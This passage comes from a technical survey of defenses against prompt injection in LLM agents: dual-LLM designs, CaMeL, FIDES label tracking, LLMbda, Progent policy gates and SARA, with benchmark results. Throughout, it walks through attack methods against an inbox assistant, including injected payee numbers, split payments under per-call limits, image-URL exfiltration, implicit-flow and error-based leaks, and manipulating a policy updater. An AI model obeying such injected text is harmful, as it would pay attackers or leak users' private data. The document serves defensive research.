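The reader may obey the hidden paragraph in step 4, but it has no way to pay anyone, so the worst result is a bad summary. Its output can also repeat the injection, so the planner must never see that output. Willison allows one exception, when the reader only sorts text into fixed categories, because the controller can verify that the output is one of them before passing it to the planner.

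Displaying a summary can also leak private data. If the summary may contain images from any website, a reader compromised by injected instructions can put private data into an image's address, and displaying the image sends that data to the attacker. Willison would therefore restrict links and images to approved sites.

Willison called the solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the planner makes the rest of the effort useless.

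Even so, the division stops many attacks. Garby and colleagues sorted the 144 security tests in AgentDojo's banking environment by what the attacker needs. In 97 of them, the attack requires a tool call that would never appear in a plan for the user's task, so fixing the plan before reading is generally enough to stop it. They found one way around this. A user task told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, and the planner wrote a program with a branch for each tool, so the instructions in the file could still determine which tools the agent called even though the plan was fixed in advance.

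### The same plan with a different payee

Suppose the user asks the assistant to pay the electricity bill that came this morning. The planner has not seen the bill, but it can still write a plan:

1. Fetch today's messages and store them as `MAIL`.
2. Have the reader find the electricity company's account number in `MAIL`, and store it as `PAYEE`.
3. Have the reader find the amount due, and store it as `AMOUNT`.
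4. Pay `AMOUNT` to `PAYEE`.

The newsletter's sender cannot add a fifth step, but can claim in the hidden paragraph that the electricity company has a new account number. The reader may return that number in step 2, and the controller would then follow the plan and pay the attacker in step 4. The trusted input *u* determines which tools appear in *A*(*u*, *d*), but the untrusted data *d* still determines the payee.

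Researchers at Google DeepMind described this flaw when they introduced a system called CaMeL. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, acknowledged that the flaw was new to him. CaMeL's planner writes its plan in a restricted form of Python. A custom interpreter runs the plan and records which values derive from which others. If the reader extracted an address from an email, the interpreter treats the address as untrusted too. It can then refuse to send anything there or ask the user first.

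According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens. None of the attacks it was designed to stop succeeded. Its designers do not consider prompt injection solved, partly because users have to write and maintain its policies.

### Labels and how they combine

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) presents FIDES, which labels every value with both its integrity ("trusted" or "untrusted") and its confidentiality ("public" or "private").

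An order on the labels determines where data may go. Write *a* ⊑ *b* if data with label *a* may flow to a place with label *b*. Then

trusted ⊑ untrusted, and public ⊑ private.

Trusted data may go where untrusted data goes, but not the reverse, and public data may go where private data goes. When a program combines two values, the result gets their join, written ⊔, which is the least restrictive label that both values may flow to:

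trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted, and public ⊔ private = private.

The two parts of a label combine separately. If the assistant writes a report from the user's bank balance (trusted, private) and a web page (untrusted, public), the report is untrusted and private. This combined label is the join of the two source labels. An order in which any two labels have a join is called a join-semilattice, though security papers usually call it a lattice.

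Developers can use finer labels. A confidentiality label can list the people who may read a document. If Ana, Ben and Cleo may read one document, and Ben, Cleo and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cleo may read a text based on both. An integrity label can list everyone who might have written a value. The join of two integrity labels combines their lists, because anyone on either list could have influenced the result.

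Nobody can reliably trace which part of a language model's input influenced which part of its output. FIDES therefore labels the output with the join of the labels of everything in the input. This is safe, but after reading one stranger's email, the planner would be as restricted as under Biba's sinking rule. To avoid this, FIDES hides values from the planner, as Willison's design does, but it hides only those whose labels would make the context more restrictive.

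### The loop with labels

FIDES changes the ordinary agent loop as follows:

1. Label the developer's prompt and the user's request trusted and public. The planner's context starts with this label.
2. Run the planner. Give its output, whether a tool call or an answer, the label of the context.
3. In a tool call, replace each variable name with the stored value, which keeps its own label.
4. Check the labels of the call and its arguments against the policy for that tool. If the check fails, block the call.
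5. Otherwise run the tool, and label its result with the join of the labels of the call, its arguments and the data the tool read.
6. Compare the label of each part of the result with the label of the context. If the part may flow to the context, add it there. If not, store it as a variable and add only the variable's name.
7. Repeat from step 2 until the planner generates an answer.

The planner can use a hidden value in two ways. It can inspect the variable, which adds the contents to its context and raises the context's label to match. It can also send the variable to a reader, whose answer becomes a new variable with the joined label.

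The planner can also restrict the reader's answer to a type, such as yes or no. FIDES can record the type in the label, and a policy may then let the planner inspect the answer and still act. A yes-or-no answer contains at most one bit of information, which is too little to carry an instruction.

The check in step 4 uses two basic policies. For a consequential action, the call and its arguments must be trusted. For a tool that sends data out, every recipient must be allowed to read the data.

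Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) illustrates confidentiality labels with an agent that handles bug reports for a software project. An attacker submits a report telling the agent to read a file of secrets and post the contents in a public comment. The planner may read the file, but doing so marks its context as private, so the software blocks the comment.

Suppose the inbox assistant's policy requires trusted calls and trusted arguments for payments. The user asks it to write a summary, pay $900 in rent and pay the electricity bill.

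| Planner's output | Labels at the check | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fetch today's mail | Trusted call | Messages stored as `MAIL`, untrusted and private |
| Have the reader summarize `MAIL` | Trusted call, untrusted argument | Allowed, since no consequential action follows; `SUMMARY` is untrusted and private |
| Pay $900 to the landlord's saved account | Trusted call, trusted arguments | Allowed |
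| Have the reader find the company's account number and the amount in `MAIL` | Trusted calls, untrusted argument | `PAYEE` and `AMOUNT` stored, untrusted and private |
| Pay `AMOUNT` to `PAYEE` | Trusted call, untrusted arguments | Blocked |
| Inspect `MAIL` | Trusted call | Messages enter the context, which becomes untrusted and private |
| Pay $480 to the account in the newsletter | Untrusted call | Blocked |

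The rent payment goes through because the mail is not yet in the planner's context. Once the planner has inspected the mail, the software would block the rent payment too. The electricity bill remains unpaid unless somebody endorses the payee and the amount.

### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with injections that name the agent's tools and order it to make certain calls. They reviewed the successes by hand and removed those that AgentDojo had misjudged. With GPT-4o as the model, these numbers of attacks succeeded:

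| Agent | Without label checks | With label checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 0 |
| FIDES | 21 | 0 |

Hiding values stopped most attacks even without the checks. The checks stopped all of them even without hiding. The reason to do both is utility, as the shares of tasks completed without an attack show. These figures are for OpenAI's reasoning model o1:

| Environment | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, checks | FIDES, checks |
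| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Workspace | 70% | 48% | 65% |
| Travel | 82% | 75% | 68% |
| Banking | 96% | 38% | 56% |
| Slack | 88% | 17% | 54% |
| Average | 84% | 44% | 61% |

The checks lowered the ordinary agent's score by an average of 40 percentage points, and hiding values recovered about 16 of them. With the weaker GPT-4o, FIDES averaged 50%, partly because the planner confused variable names. Newer models would probably make fewer such mistakes, but they would not help with tasks that the policy forbids. In banking and Slack, more than 40% of tasks require a plan that depends on what the agent reads.

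Some of the loss is avoidable. In one Slack task, the planner listed all the channels although the user had named the right one, and the unnecessary call made its context untrusted. The planner in FIDES does not receive the policies that the software enforces, so it cannot plan around them. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) introduces a successor, Prudentia, that gives the planner its own label and each tool's policy. Before inspecting a variable, the planner must also explain why and list the calls it intends to make afterwards. These changes raised the rate of task completion without human help by up to 9% over FIDES.

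The zeros in the attack table are less reassuring because Costa and colleagues tested a weaker payment policy than the one in the inbox example. Their policy required the call to be trusted but did not check the labels on its arguments. It would therefore allow the payment of `AMOUNT` to `PAYEE` even if the newsletter had supplied the account number. The injections in the test tried to make the agent call tools, so they would rarely have exploited this gap. Checking the argument labels would close this gap but would also block AgentDojo's task of paying a bill from a file.

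### What the LLMbda calculus proves

The LLMbda calculus, by Garby and colleagues, is a small programming language in which developers write the agent's loop themselves, whereas FIDES has a fixed loop. One operation copies the agent's conversation for a side task and discards the copy afterwards. Another empties the conversation. A developer can combine them to make a reader that starts with an empty conversation, processes an email and returns only a labeled value. The model can also generate code for the agent to run, and everything that code computes carries at least the label of the conversation that produced the code.

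Their theorem concerns an observer who sees only values up to a certain label, for example only the trusted ones. Run the agent with two inputs that look the same to this observer, such as the same request with two different inboxes. Let *μ*(*q*) and *ν*(*q*) be the probabilities that the agent finishes with the visible result *q* in each case. These may add up to less than 1, since a run can hang or a check can stop it. The theorem states that there is a single function *ω*, also adding up to at most 1, such that

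*μ*(*q*) ≤ *ω*(*q*) and *ν*(*q*) ≤ *ω*(*q*) for every *q*.

If the agent always finishes, *μ* and *ν* each add up to 1. Both must then equal *ω*, so the inbox has no effect on the visible results. If the agent sometimes fails to finish, the inbox can have a limited effect:

½ Σ |*μ*(*q*) − *ν*(*q*)| ≤ ½ (*h*₁ + *h*₂),

where *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the probabilities of not finishing with each inbox. If the agent fails to finish in 2% of runs with one inbox and 6% with the other, the two distributions can differ by at most 4 percentage points.

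FIDES has a weaker guarantee, called explicit secrecy. For any given sequence of tool calls, private data do not affect what the calls write to public places, but private data may affect which sequence the agent follows. Costa and colleagues also treat the model as deterministic in their proof.

The LLMbda theorem doesn't require the model to behave well. It holds even if an attacker controls everything the model generates. It does depend on several other assumptions:

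- Developers have labeled all incoming data correctly.
- Every dangerous tool has a check.
- All data sources are part of the program. In the tests, this meant simulating the bank inside the language.
- For integrity, the plan contains no endorsements.

The theorem also covers only the final results, so it ignores how long the agent takes.

To test whether such an agent is useful, Garby and colleagues built one called Randori and ran it on AgentDojo's banking tasks. They also ran CaMeL with and without its policy checks. Using GPT-5.2, the agents completed these shares of tasks when there was no attack:

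| Agent | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- |
| Randori | 75% |
| CaMeL, checks off | 67% |
| CaMeL, checks on | 38% |

There were only 16 tasks, each run three times, and the margins of error are 19 to 27 points. Randori therefore did about as well as CaMeL without checks. CaMeL's 38% is far below the 77% that Narisetty and colleagues cite, but the 77% covers all of AgentDojo and comes from a different model. Many tasks in the Banking environment also depend on untrusted files.

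Across three models, attacks on Randori succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had told the agent to read a file and make the payment described there, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. CaMeL's designers reported the same failure and considered it outside what their system should prevent. Randori made the payment because its planner is allowed to write endorsements into its own plan. When Garby and colleagues removed this permission, the attack failed, but task completion fell from 75% to 63% with one model and from 65% to 54% with another.

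The planner writes these endorsements before it has seen any outside data, so an injected email cannot cause it to add one. But the theorem does not prevent the planner from endorsing too much, and here a language model makes the endorsements rather than the user.

### Information carried by a branch

Labels on values can miss information that an agent reveals through its actions. Suppose a program emails the word "hello" to a stranger only if the user's bank balance is above $10,000. The message contains nothing private, but its arrival reveals that the balance is above $10,000. Computer scientists call this an implicit flow. Implicit flows also threaten integrity, because a stranger's email could determine whether the assistant pays the rent even when the payee and the amount are trusted.

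The usual remedy is to apply the label of a condition to everything the program does because of it. CaMeL does this, so it would block the "hello" message. Garby and colleagues found that a longer program can get around the rule:

```
a = True
b = True
if balance > 10000: a = False
if a: b = False
if b: send_email(stranger, "hello")
```

If the balance is high, the third line sets `a` to False and the interpreter marks it private. The program then skips the assignment in the fourth line. The interpreter cannot mark an assignment that it never runs, so `b` remains True and public, and the email goes out. If the balance is low, `a` remains True and public, the fourth line sets `b` to False, and no email goes out. In both cases `b` is marked public, although it reveals whether the balance is above $10,000. The computer scientist J. S. Fenton described this trick in 1974.

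A stricter rule prevents it by stopping any program that tries to change a public variable inside a private branch. The program above would stop at the third line if the balance were high. LLMbda applies this rule to the agent's conversation. The rule also stops harmless programs, including ones that would never have revealed the variable.

FIDES does not track private information through branches. Costa and colleagues argue that full protection would in effect ban any tool with publicly visible effects once the agent had used a tool that might return private data. FIDES is stricter about integrity. If the planner inspects an email to decide whether to pay, its context becomes untrusted and the software blocks the payment.

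The exception for yes-or-no answers weakens this protection. Each answer carries at most one bit, but a planner can ask many questions. Fourteen answers are enough to identify any four-digit PIN, since 2¹⁴ is more than 10,000. Developers could limit the number of such answers in a run, but the agent then couldn't complete tasks that need more decisions than the limit allows. Costa and colleagues did not test restricted answers, so their results don't show how this would work in practice.

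### Errors, retries and timing

An error can reveal private data if it occurs only when the data have a certain value. The stricter rule for branches has this problem too, because a program that stops at the third line reveals that the balance is high. One such error reveals one bit, which most guarantees allow, but repeated errors can reveal more.

CaMeL's interpreter runs inside an ordinary Python loop that lets the planner try again after a failure. Each attempt starts with clean labels, even though the previous error may have depended on private data. Garby and colleagues note that an attacker could use each attempt to learn another bit of a secret from whether the policy blocked the attempt. CaMeL censors its error messages, but without a guarantee that this prevents leaks. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL's designers also demonstrated a leak through errors that an attacker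 triggers.

Randori avoids the problem by having the planner rehearse its program on an artificial bank account and repair it until it works. The agent then runs the program on the user's real account. Errors in the rehearsal cannot reveal private data, because the artificial account contains none. However, real data may cause errors that the rehearsal did not, and by then the planner can no longer repair the program. In particular, the rehearsal never triggers label violations, because it treats all data as trusted.

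Timing can leak information even when every call succeeds. If the assistant does extra work when the balance is high, someone waiting for its email can infer from the delay that the balance is high. Costa and colleagues' guarantee does not cover timing or the length of network packets. A general remedy is to release visible actions on a fixed schedule. Every task then takes as long as the slowest one, which adds long delays for agents whose model calls vary from seconds to minutes.

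### Wrong labels at the source

Every guarantee for these systems depends on labelling data correctly when they come in. Narisetty and colleagues found that none of the systems they surveyed specified this step well enough.

Willison warned in 2023 that his design fails if someone tricks the user into pasting hostile text into the request. An interface could label everything pasted as untrusted and hide it from the planner. But users also paste their own notes and instructions, and would then have to mark those as trusted.

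Missing labels can also cause errors. In May 2026, Microsoft added an experimental version of FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. If a developer forgets to label a tool's results, the software treats them as trusted and public. If the tool were a web search, every page it returned would be trusted as much as the user's request. Microsoft has asked developers whether unlabeled tools should count as untrusted instead. That would be safer, but results from harmless tools could then block later actions until someone labeled the tools. The same kind of error would occur if an agent saved a summary without its label and read it back in a later session.

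Even a careful developer has to decide which parts of a tool result a stranger could have written. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it, so their labels matched the attacks in the test. Developers of real products can't do this, because they have no list of future attacks.

One banking task shows how such labels could fail outside the benchmark. The user asked the agent to change the account's password if there was a suspicious transaction. The transaction descriptions were untrusted and hidden, but the amounts counted as trusted. The planner judged a large amount suspicious and changed the password. This broke no rule, because no attack in AgentDojo used the amounts. In a real account, anyone who sends the user money chooses the amount, so a stranger could trigger the password change.

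Costa and colleagues mention relabelling a document as trusted after a detector finds no injection in it, though they caution against relying too heavily on such detectors. Fewer tasks would fail, but an attacker who got past the detector would also get past the label check. Nasr and colleagues bypassed most of the detectors they tested.

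## Checking each action against a policy: Progent

FIDES and CaMeL hide untrusted text from the planner or track where each value came from. A simpler defense lets the agent read anything and checks only its tool calls. The inbox assistant may read the hidden paragraph and try to obey it, but software outside the model checks each payment against a list of rules and blocks any that no rule permits.

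*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a policy gate of this kind. An agent affects the outside world only through tool calls, and each call has a tool name and typed arguments, so ordinary code can check it exactly. The gate does not depend on how the agent works. Developers can add it with a few lines of code, and users of a finished product can apply it by routing the agent's traffic through a proxy. The proxy does not cover tools built into the agent, so in that mode Progent can fail Anderson's requirement that every access go through the gate.

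### Three rules for the inbox

A Progent policy is a list of rules. Each rule allows or forbids one tool under conditions on its arguments, such as a maximum amount, a list of accepted values or a text pattern. For every call, Progent checks the rules that forbid the tool first, then the rules that allow it, and applies the first rule that matches. If no rule matches, Progent blocks the call.

Suppose the user asks the assistant to summarize today's mail, pay $900 rent to the landlord, and pay the electricity bill, which is usually about $100. In shorthand, the policy might be:

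```
allow read_mail when date == today
allow pay when payee == LANDLORD and amount <= 900
allow pay when amount <= 150
```

The third rule names no payee because the account number is in the bill, which the assistant has not read yet.

This policy blocks the order in the newsletter to pay $480, because the payee is not the landlord and the amount is above $150. It would also block an order to forward the inbox to a stranger, since no rule allows sending mail.

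A rule can specify whether Progent responds to a refused action by stopping the agent, asking the user, or returning an error message. Shi and colleagues used the error message in their experiments. It gives the reason for the refusal, repeats the user's task and suggests trying other tools or arguments. The message lets the assistant go on to pay the rent, but it could also help a hijacked assistant, which might respond to a message about the $150 limit by trying a smaller payment.

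Suppose the newsletter's sender instead asks for four payments of $120. Each one satisfies the third rule, so the attacker gets $480. Progent's rules apply to one call at a time and cannot limit a total. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls this "semantic privilege escalation", in which every call is authorized but their combined effect goes beyond what the user intended. A limit on the total would reduce the loss, but a single payment of $120 to the attacker would still pass. Shi and colleagues state that Progent cannot stop attacks that stay within the privileges the task needs.

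### Who writes the rules

An organization, a developer and a user can each write generic rules by hand. These rules apply to every task and follow a fixed order of priority. If a generic rule forbids a call, no task-specific rule can permit it.

A language model writes the rest. Before the agent reads anything, the model generates a policy for the task from the user's request and the list of tools. No outsider can influence this first policy, because it depends only on trusted input.

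The first policy is often too narrow, however. Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first the agent may only search for that email. The list turns out to ask for a summary of recent mail, posted to the user's Slack account, so the agent needs more tools. After each tool call, Progent can therefore update the policy:

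1. A model sees the request, the tools and the call, but not its result, and decides whether the result might require a change.
2. If so, the model reads the result and drafts a new policy.
3. A solver, which is a program that settles logical questions mechanically, checks whether the draft permits any call that the current policy blocks.
4. If it does not, Progent applies the draft at once. If it does, the draft is an expansion and needs approval.

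Write *S*(*P*) for the set of calls that policy *P* permits. Progent applies a new policy *P′* without approval only if *S*(*P′*) ⊆ *S*(*P*), so between approvals

*S*(*P*₁) ⊇ *S*(*P*₂) ⊇ *S*(*P*₃) ⊇ …

Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement. In the example, adding the Slack tool expands the policy, while restricting Slack messages to the user's own account, once the agent has looked it up, narrows it. If one of the recent emails then contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, and the model drafts a rule that would allow this, the solver flags another expansion.

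The approver can be a person, a list of tools whose expansions are always acceptable, or a setting that accepts or refuses every expansion.

### Results with GPT-4o

With GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, Progent reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 1.0%, compared with 39.9% for an undefended agent. On Agent Security Bench, which has ten kinds of agents and five attack templates, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Progent preserved utility on both benchmarks. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on Agent Security Bench used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. When the researchers wrote the rules by hand, no attacks succeeded on that benchmark.

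Both headline results come from a setting that approves every expansion, which Shi and colleagues chose to imitate a careless user. In that setting the solver's verdict changes nothing. The 1.0% therefore shows how well GPT-4o writes policies and resists injections while updating them, and it does not test monotonic confinement. They also compared other settings on AgentDojo:

| Setting | Attack success rate |
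| --- | --- |
| No defense | 39.9% |
| First policy, never updated | 2.5% |
| Updates on, every expansion refused | Slightly below 1.0% |
| Updates on, every expansion approved | 1.0% |
| A person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

Only 6% of updates were expansions, so a reviewer would have had little to do. But the 0% result depends on the reviewer never granting unrestricted payments and rejecting any rule that adds a malicious address.

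The first policy alone stops most attacks, partly because AgentDojo's tasks are predictable. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks in which the agent cannot predict the sequence of tool calls from the request. Shi and colleagues also left out two attacker goals in which the injection steers the agent to a different but legitimate hotel. Progent could not have stopped these, because the user wanted to book a hotel.

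### A replication on a small model

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues repeated the test with expansions enabled, using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, as both the agent and the policy writer. They used AgentDojo's standard attack and an adaptive one they wrote, which was meant to get the policy writer to permit the attacker's action by presenting it as a routine step the user had already authorized.

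| Environment | Attack success, no defense | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack | Utility, no defense | Utility, Progent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

The utility figures are for the standard attack. Progent stopped most attacks, but the agent also completed far fewer tasks in two of the three environments. In Workspace, the small model did not follow injected instructions even without a defense, so the zeros there lower every mean without testing the defense. Excluding Workspace, the means are about 39%, 6% and 4%.

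The adaptive attack did slightly worse than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that making the order sound routine also made the agent less likely to follow it. The low success rate may therefore be due as much to a weak attack as to a strong defense.

Progent also required about 15 times as many model calls per task. Its design adds one call at the start and at most two after each tool call, which would only about triple the total. The agent probably made many more attempts after refusals, though Narisetty and colleagues do not break the figure down.

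The study is small, covering one weak model, one adaptive template and 24 user tasks. The result was stable across three repeat runs on those tasks, but it may not hold on others. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on the same principle. They did not test an attack that uses only authorized actions, which they name as the next experiment.

### A stronger attacker and longer tasks

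*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger attacker, a language model that rewrites the injection over six rounds with only the number of successful attempts as feedback. Against PIGuard, a detector that had blocked every standard attack on a GPT-4o-mini agent, the rewritten injections succeeded 28.0% of the time. Against Progent they succeeded 7.7% of the time, about the same as the standard attack's 8.2%, compared with 52.4% for an undefended agent. Rewording helps against a detector because the detector's decision depends on the text, while Progent checks only the resulting call.

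To save money, Ma and colleagues developed the attacks against one policy-writing model and measured them against another. This made the attacker weaker than it could have been, so they describe their attack success rates as a lower bound. Progent made less difference with newer agents. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the rewritten attacks succeeded 1.8% of the time without a defense and 0.5% with Progent.

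Progent lost more utility on longer tasks. AgentDyn, the benchmark by Li and colleagues, has 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life. The tasks take seven steps on average and cannot be fully planned in advance, and the agent has about 33 tools. With GPT-4o, Progent reduced attack success from 37.8% to 1.7%, but utility without an attack fell from 53.3% to 6.7%. Li and colleagues found that the policy writer struggled to assign permissions over so many tools, and its errors accumulated until Progent was blocking almost everything useful.

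A configuration problem may explain part of this. According to *Evolution Under Fire* (2026), the released code for running Progent on AgentDyn leaves policy updates off by default, so Progent would keep its first policy even on tasks that need the policy to change. However, Li and colleagues describe Progent as updating its policy during their tests. Ma and colleagues also describe updates at every step, and they still measured utility below 7% with two other models.

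Agents that completed few tasks were not always secure. In AgentDyn's daily-life environment, which includes email and bill payments, a GPT-4o-mini agent with Progent completed 5% of its tasks when nobody was attacking. Under the rewritten attacks, it carried out the attacker's goal in 28.5% of tests. Ma and colleagues do not explain this, but policies for handling email and bills may already permit the tools an attacker wants.

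### How information regains a path to authority

When a model revises the policy after reading a tool result such as an email, the email's sender can influence which actions are allowed, even though the gate still enforces the policy exactly. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticizes Progent for this, warning that hostile tool results may lead the updater to relax the constraints.

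With automatic approval, the only protection on this path is the updating model's resistance to injections. Shi and colleagues attacked that model directly, for example with text telling it to allow all tools, and attack success rose only slightly. This is encouraging, but the same kind of evidence once supported trained models and detectors, most of which later failed against stronger attacks.

Refusing every expansion keeps every permitted call within *S*(*P*₁), where *P*₁ depends only on the trusted request *u*. The inbox then cannot add to the set of permitted actions, but it can still determine which of them the agent takes. This is weaker than the strict split, which requires the same actions whatever the inbox contains.

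Narrowing can also serve an attacker. The third inbox rule allows payments of up to $150 to anyone. Suppose the newsletter claims that the electricity company has a new account number, and the updater believes it. The updater might then draft this replacement:

```
allow pay when payee == ATTACKER and amount <= 150
```

The new rule permits fewer calls than the old one, so Progent would apply it without approval, then allow the attacker's payment and block payment of the real electricity bill. Narrowing only removes permissions, which is why Shi and colleagues call it safe, but it can leave a harmful permission in place. None of their published tests targets this weakness.

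### Separating a prompt to act from permission to act

An August 2026 paper, *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026), proposes a different way to handle information that arrives during a task. Its system, SARA, lets a tool output prompt an action but never lets that prompting count as authorization. SARA keeps three records:

- A contract, drawn up from the user's request alone, lists the kinds of effects the user permits and on whom or what. It never grows.
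- A list of induced actions. A model reads each tool output without seeing the user's request and reports whether the text urges an action. If so, SARA stores the tool and the argument values, such as a payment to a certain account. The entry stays for the rest of the task.
- A history of calls that SARA allowed and that succeeded, with their results.

Once any output has urged an action, SARA reviews every later call that has side effects. The call must fit the contract, any objects it depends on must come from the history, and every argument needs support from the user's request, the history or a safe default. SARA treats an email address in a contact list as ordinary data, so a later call may use it. If the address first appeared in an instruction to forward a report there, only the user's request can make it acceptable, even if it appears again in a later search result.

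The test used four fixed attack wordings, with these results:

| Agent and benchmark | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, SARA | Utility without attack, undefended | Utility without attack, SARA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini, AgentDojo | 15.79% | 0.06% | 72.5% | 66.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, AgentDyn | 16.07% | 0.17% | 65.0% | 56.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, AgentDojo | 33.28% | 0.62% | 87.7% | 81.2% |
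| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, AgentDyn | 30.91% | 0.63% | 79.0% | 67.1% |

CaMeL had even lower attack success than SARA in three of the four settings, but it lowered utility by 16 to 40 percentage points, compared with 6 to 12 for SARA. SARA roughly doubled the amount of text the models had to read. Without the list of induced actions, attack success with GPT-4o-mini rose to between 3.0% and 3.4%. Removing the history lowered task completion under attack by 10 to 13 percentage points but did not make the agent less secure.

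The paper does not compare SARA with Progent. The closest competitor in the test is ClawGuard, which also derives rules from the user's goal and checks calls before they run. It let through 4.3% to 7.0% of attacks. Comparing SARA's figures with Progent's from other papers would be misleading because the SARA team's version of AgentDyn has 141 tasks instead of 60, and its undefended GPT-4o-mini agent completed 65% of them, compared with 47% in the test by Ma and colleagues.

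SARA's review relies on a language model's judgment, so the paper claims no formal guarantee, and nobody has published an adaptive attack on SARA. In the electricity bill example, an attacker might start by forging a bill that lists only an account number and an amount. That bill contains nothing urging an action, and if no other output does either, SARA never reviews the payment. The paper excludes attacks that work purely by supplying false data. If an honest bill includes the text "please pay $90 to this account", which does urge an action, SARA would record the account number and might refuse the payment because the user never supplied that number.

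### Rules that nobody updates

If people write the rules beforehand and no model can change them, an injected email cannot affect the policy. Such rules are also easier to inspect than ones a model generates for each task. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a way to test a gate that enforces such rules independently of the agent. The test inserts the attacker's tool call directly into the agent's run, as though the model were fully hijacked, so the model's resistance to injections cannot make the gate look more effective than it is.

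A fixed policy still lets some attacks through. *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (2026) replayed AgentDojo's scripted tool calls through a policy gateway without running an agent. Of the 588 attack cases that needed a call with side effects, the gateway blocked 523. In the other 65, or about one in nine, the policy allowed every call the attacker needed. The gateway also blocked at least one necessary call in 6 of the 97 legitimate tasks.

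A stricter policy blocks more legitimate work. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), the main rule permitted payments only to payees on a fixed list. It blocked seven attacker-directed calls from hijacked models, but also one legitimate first payment to a new payee, which lowered utility from 100% to 80%. One payment could cause such a large drop only because the test had very few tasks. Attacks had also not succeeded on either model even without the gateway.

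For the inbox assistant, a list of known payees would stop both the $480 payment and the four payments of $120. The rent would go through, and so would the electricity bill if the company's account was already on the list. If the company really changed its account, the assistant could not pay the bill until somebody updated the list.

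## Tasks in which untrusted text must decide the action

The electricity company would probably announce a new account number by email, and many other ordinary requests also depend on what an email contains. Suppose the user tells the inbox assistant, "Read this email and, if it proposes a meeting, add it to my calendar." A short argument seems to show that no strictly split agent can do this:

1. The right action depends on what the email contains.
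2. The email is untrusted data.
3. The strict split forbids consequential actions from depending on untrusted data.
4. Therefore an agent that obeys the strict split cannot do the task.

The argument is valid. Let *d* be an email that proposes a meeting and *d′* one that doesn't. The user wants a calendar entry after *d* and none after *d′*, but the split requires *A*(*u*, *d*) = *A*(*u*, *d′*), so the assistant must get at least one of them wrong. A better model would not help, because no model can satisfy the equation and handle both emails correctly.

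### Testing the premises

For some tasks, the right action doesn't depend on what the agent reads. *SPIDES* (2026), which describes a security system for browser agents, calls a task data-independent if the agent can choose the tool calls and their arguments without relying on untrusted or private data. Paying the rent to a saved account is data-independent, but the meeting request isn't.

Estimates of how many tasks are data-dependent vary with the definition. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites. A fixed program could do everything in 81% of the tasks. The other 19% needed a model to interpret text, but no task took its steps from the page. These figures understate the problem for the strict split. One of the paper's examples of a safe task is adding the highest-rated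 headphones under $200 to a shopping cart. The steps are fixed, but strangers' ratings determine the product, so the equation forbids the task if filling a cart counts as a consequential action.

*Trident* (2026) grades requests by how much they let untrusted content decide. A request to tell Jane that the user will be late leaves the content nothing to decide. The meeting request lets it decide whether to act and for what date. "Do what Jane's email says" lets it decide everything, and *Trident* concedes that no policy can always distinguish the user's intent from an attacker's in that case.

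The user could also avoid this conclusion by treating the email as trusted, for instance by declaring a colleague a trusted sender, which gives the colleague some of the user's authority. But an attacker may have taken over the colleague's account, or the colleague may forward a stranger's text. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) suggests a narrower kind of trust, in which an agent looking for an email from a certain address endorses the sender but not necessarily the content. Even then, if the assistant finds the email by searching message bodies, a stranger can influence which sender comes up by writing a message that matches the search.

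The remaining premise concerns the split itself, which is stated both in words and as an equation. Under the verbal rule, information may inform an action but never authorize one. This rule permits the task because the user's request already authorized both outcomes, an entry if the email proposes a meeting and no entry otherwise, and the email only determines which one applies. The equation forbids every dependence on untrusted data, including dependence the user asked for, so the argument refutes the equation but not the verbal rule.

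The looser rule protects the user only if the request limits what the agent may do. Someone who writes "do what Jane's email says" has arguably authorized the agent to follow any instruction in the email.

Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues (2026), in *Secure-CUA*, make such limits exact with what they call bounded endorsement. Before the agent reads any untrusted text, the system fixes two functions. One, *f*, determines which values may come out of the text, and the other, *g*, determines how they may affect the action:

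action = *g*(trusted input, *f*(untrusted text)).

For the meeting, *f* could return a yes or no, a date and a time. Then *g* would either do nothing or add an entry with no guests to the user's calendar. The email could not cause a payment, because *g* includes no payment action.

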